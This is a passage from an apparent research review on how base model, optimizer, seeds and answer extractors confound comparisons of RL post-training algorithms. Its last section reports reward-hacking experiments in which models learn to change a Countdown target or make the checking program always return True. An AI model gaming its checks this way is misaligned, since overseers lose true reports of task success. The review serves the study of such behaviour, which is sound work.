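| AdamW | 69.5 | 58.2 | 27.6 |
| SGD | 70.0 | 56.8 | 29.6 |
| SGD with momentum | 67.3 | 57.7 | 27.9 |
| RMSProp (adaptive steps, no momentum) | 71.1 | 59.0 | 28.4 |

Average scores vary by 41 points across models and by 1.9 points across optimizers. But with a limit of 3,000 tokens, SGD with momentum scored 8.7 points below plain SGD on Qwen3-8B and slightly above it on Qwen3-1.7B. The entire 8.7-point gap comes from two AIME tests, which have 60 problems in total. An apparent interaction between model and optimizer can therefore come from a few hard problems and a tight token limit.

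The optimizer still mattered on code, where replacing AdamW with SGD raised Qwen3-1.7B's average pass@1 on four programming tests by 8.7 points. That is about twice the 4.3-point spread that Yue and colleagues found among six RL algorithms on held-out mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B. Comparisons of PPO and GRPO usually keep the optimizer fixed, so they don't measure this effect.

Algorithms can also produce different behaviour on one model and the same behaviour on another. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) trained search agents with REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO. On the stronger model, the REINFORCE agent learned to search sparingly, while the PPO agent searched about as often on simple questions as on ones that needed several steps. On Qwen2.5-3B, all three algorithms produced an agent that searched exactly once per question.

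Larger studies exist, but they don't cover every combination of base model and algorithm. According to *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs, but at a single model size.

### Errors larger than the algorithm effect

The algorithm effects in the worked example are below 2 points, which is smaller than several ordinary measurement errors. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) evaluated nine trained models 20 times each, changing only the sampling seed. The standard deviation of pass@1 ranged from 5 to 15 points. Changing the hardware moved a model's AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, and changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15.

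They recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs. If a model solves each of 30 problems with a probability of 30%, the score from one run has a standard deviation of 8.4 points, and the average of ten runs has one of 2.6. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so ten runs on AIME alone are too few to tell whether a 2-point difference between algorithms is real.

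More evaluation doesn't remove the effect of the training seed, because each seed produces a different model. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and a variant called Cue-GRPO, using three seeds. On AIME, Cue-GRPO's pass@1 was 1.0 point higher than GRPO's with one seed, but 0.1 and 0.5 points lower with the other two. The main experiment used the seed that gave the 1.0-point gain. Cue-GRPO's advantage at pass@256 was more reliable, ranging from 2.3 to 4.4 points across the three seeds.

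Averaging scores over several tests makes modest differences between algorithms easier to detect. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), averages over six mathematics tests had a standard deviation of only 0.4 to 0.6 points between training seeds. VEPO, an alternative to GRPO, led by 1.9 to 2.4 points in all six paired comparisons, so three seeds per model were enough to show a clear difference.

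A standard deviation of zero across seeds can indicate a bug. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* initially found identical results from different seeds because a software component ignored the seed and always used the same data order. After the fix, two DPO runs on the 3B model scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

Unequal tuning can decide a comparison just as easily. In that study, a 1.5B model trained with the CISPO loss scored only 5.2%, down from 31.2% before training. But Khatri and colleagues found CISPO among the best losses they tried. They capped the probability ratio at 4 to 8, whereas the failed runs used limits of 0.8 and 1.2. A collapse this large is stronger evidence of a problem with the settings or implementation than with the algorithm. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SGD needs a much larger learning rate than AdamW, so a test at AdamW's usual rate would have made SGD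 look useless.

*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) takes a fairer approach. It compared GRPO with CompPO over five seeds, then repeated the comparison at three learning rates, with the penalty for drifting from the original model set to suit each method. CompPO led by 5.4 to 6.8 points at the best checkpoint and by 7.2 to 8.0 at the end of training. The size of the lead depended on the choice of checkpoint because GRPO lost more accuracy late in training.

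### The same answer in a different place

Tests usually use a program called an answer extractor to find the final answer in a model's text. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much the extractor affects gains from RL. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B answered a science question with "The correct answer is B", and its RL-trained version put B inside a "boxed" command. Both answers were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks only the RL-trained model's answer as correct.

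Lyu rescored the same outputs with an extractor that accepts either form. For four 7B models trained by the SimpleRL team, the average gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics fell from 22.5 points to 4.0. Format accounted for 82% of the gain in the pooled comparisons, or 77% when language models read the responses instead.

The measured size of a gain on identical outputs differed by a median of 15 points between extractors taken from public code. Lyu applied some of these extractors to tests that their developers hadn't used them for, so the 82% is not an estimate for published results in general. On free-form mathematics, where both the base and the trained models boxed nearly all their answers, the format gain was close to zero. It was also almost absent in a 32B model trained with another recipe, whose base model boxed its answers when asked.

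A format error can be mistaken for any effect in the two-way model. It looks like a base effect if one family boxes its answers before training and another doesn't, and like an algorithm effect if one algorithm teaches the format faster. If the algorithm teaches it faster on only some models, the error looks like an interaction. Scoring the stored answers with a second extractor to check for this takes little effort and no new training.

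### A minimum design

The number of seeds follows from the size of the difference and the noise. To detect a difference d between two algorithms 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, each algorithm needs about

n = 15.7 × (seed standard deviation / d)²

runs. For a standard deviation of 5 points, that means about 16 seeds per algorithm to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and 98 for 2 points. With a standard deviation of 1 point, which broad tests can achieve, a 2-point gain needs only about four. Detecting a 2-point interaction takes about eight seeds per pairing, because it compares two differences and so contains twice the variance. These are lower limits, since researchers must also estimate the noise from the same few runs.

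A study that aims to separate base model and algorithm would need at least the following:

| Requirement | Minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Three families at similar sizes, and a second size for at least one | Separates family from size and shows whether rankings change |
| Tuning | The same number of trial configurations for every pairing | Prevents a badly tuned method from losing by default |
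| Training seeds | About eight per pairing, with a check that the seeds change the run | Allows a test for interactions |
| Evaluation | Several tests newer than all the models, at least ten runs on small ones, and two extractors | Limits contamination, sampling noise and format errors |
| Control | Random rewards on every model | Shows how much improvement needs no information about correctness |

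Running two algorithms on three models with eight seeds takes 48 runs. Random-reward runs with one of the algorithms add 24, and six trial configurations per model-algorithm pairing add 36, for a total of 108. Testing the second model size adds more. This takes a lot of compute for large models but is feasible for small ones. The roughly 240 runs in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* took about 235 GPU-hours, although most of them used methods that need less compute than RL.

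In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, which makes the need for several model families particularly clear. Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting seed variance, results on newer tests and results with random rewards.

### Learning to exploit a flawed verifier

If a verifier accepts wrong answers, RL can also reinforce the methods that produced them. Models differ in whether they find and repeat those methods.

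Base models also differ in how well they tolerate random reward errors. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500 with rewards reversed on 40% of training questions, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. A standard analysis predicts that such errors shrink the useful signal to 1 minus the sum of the rates at which wrong answers are accepted and correct answers are rejected. The predicted signal is 0.2 for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama, so Llama collapsed despite having twice as much.

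In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to cheat. A model receives one file with a Countdown problem and another with the program that checks the solution, and it may rewrite both. It earns the reward if it finds a valid expression, changes the target number to one it can reach, or makes the checker always return "True". The researchers also checked each answer against the original problem, but didn't use that result in training.

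Of eight models trained with GRPO, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. This is weak evidence of a family difference, because at least five of the eight were Qwen models. Two models picked at random from the eight would both be Qwen at least about 36% of the time.

The researchers then fine-tuned the other six models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which involved cheating, and repeated the RL. At their peaks during training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated on 80–90% of answers. The cheating rate stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

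Llama lost its resistance to cheating in a further experiment, where both models were trained before RL on mixtures of 2,000 examples, 5% to 20% of which contained cheating. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated in about 80% of its answers, and Qwen2.5-3B in only about 19% to 52%. Which family cheated more therefore depended on the examples used before RL.

Those examples also affected the method of cheating. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned through RL alone, always changed the target, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, almost always disabled the checker. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the 7B model's fine-tuning data, cheating stayed near zero throughout the same RL training.

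This is good evidence that a small amount of earlier data can determine which behaviour RL amplifies. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because the models were mostly instruction-tuned and the researchers introduced the examples through fine-tuning. Instruction-tuned models may also have been through RL already. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies cheating in two models from late 2024, chosen because RLVR was not yet a standard part of their developers' training.

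The experiment also kept the algorithm fixed, so it can't show whether PPO or rejection sampling would have led to less cheating. It doesn't establish that other trained behaviours begin before RL, either. The two models that cheated without o4-mini's examples may have discovered the loophole during RL or carried over a tendency from earlier training. Khalifa and colleagues don't extend their conclusions to scheming or deliberate underperformance, which would require a model to pursue its own aims, whereas cheating on Countdown requires only a loophole that earns reward.
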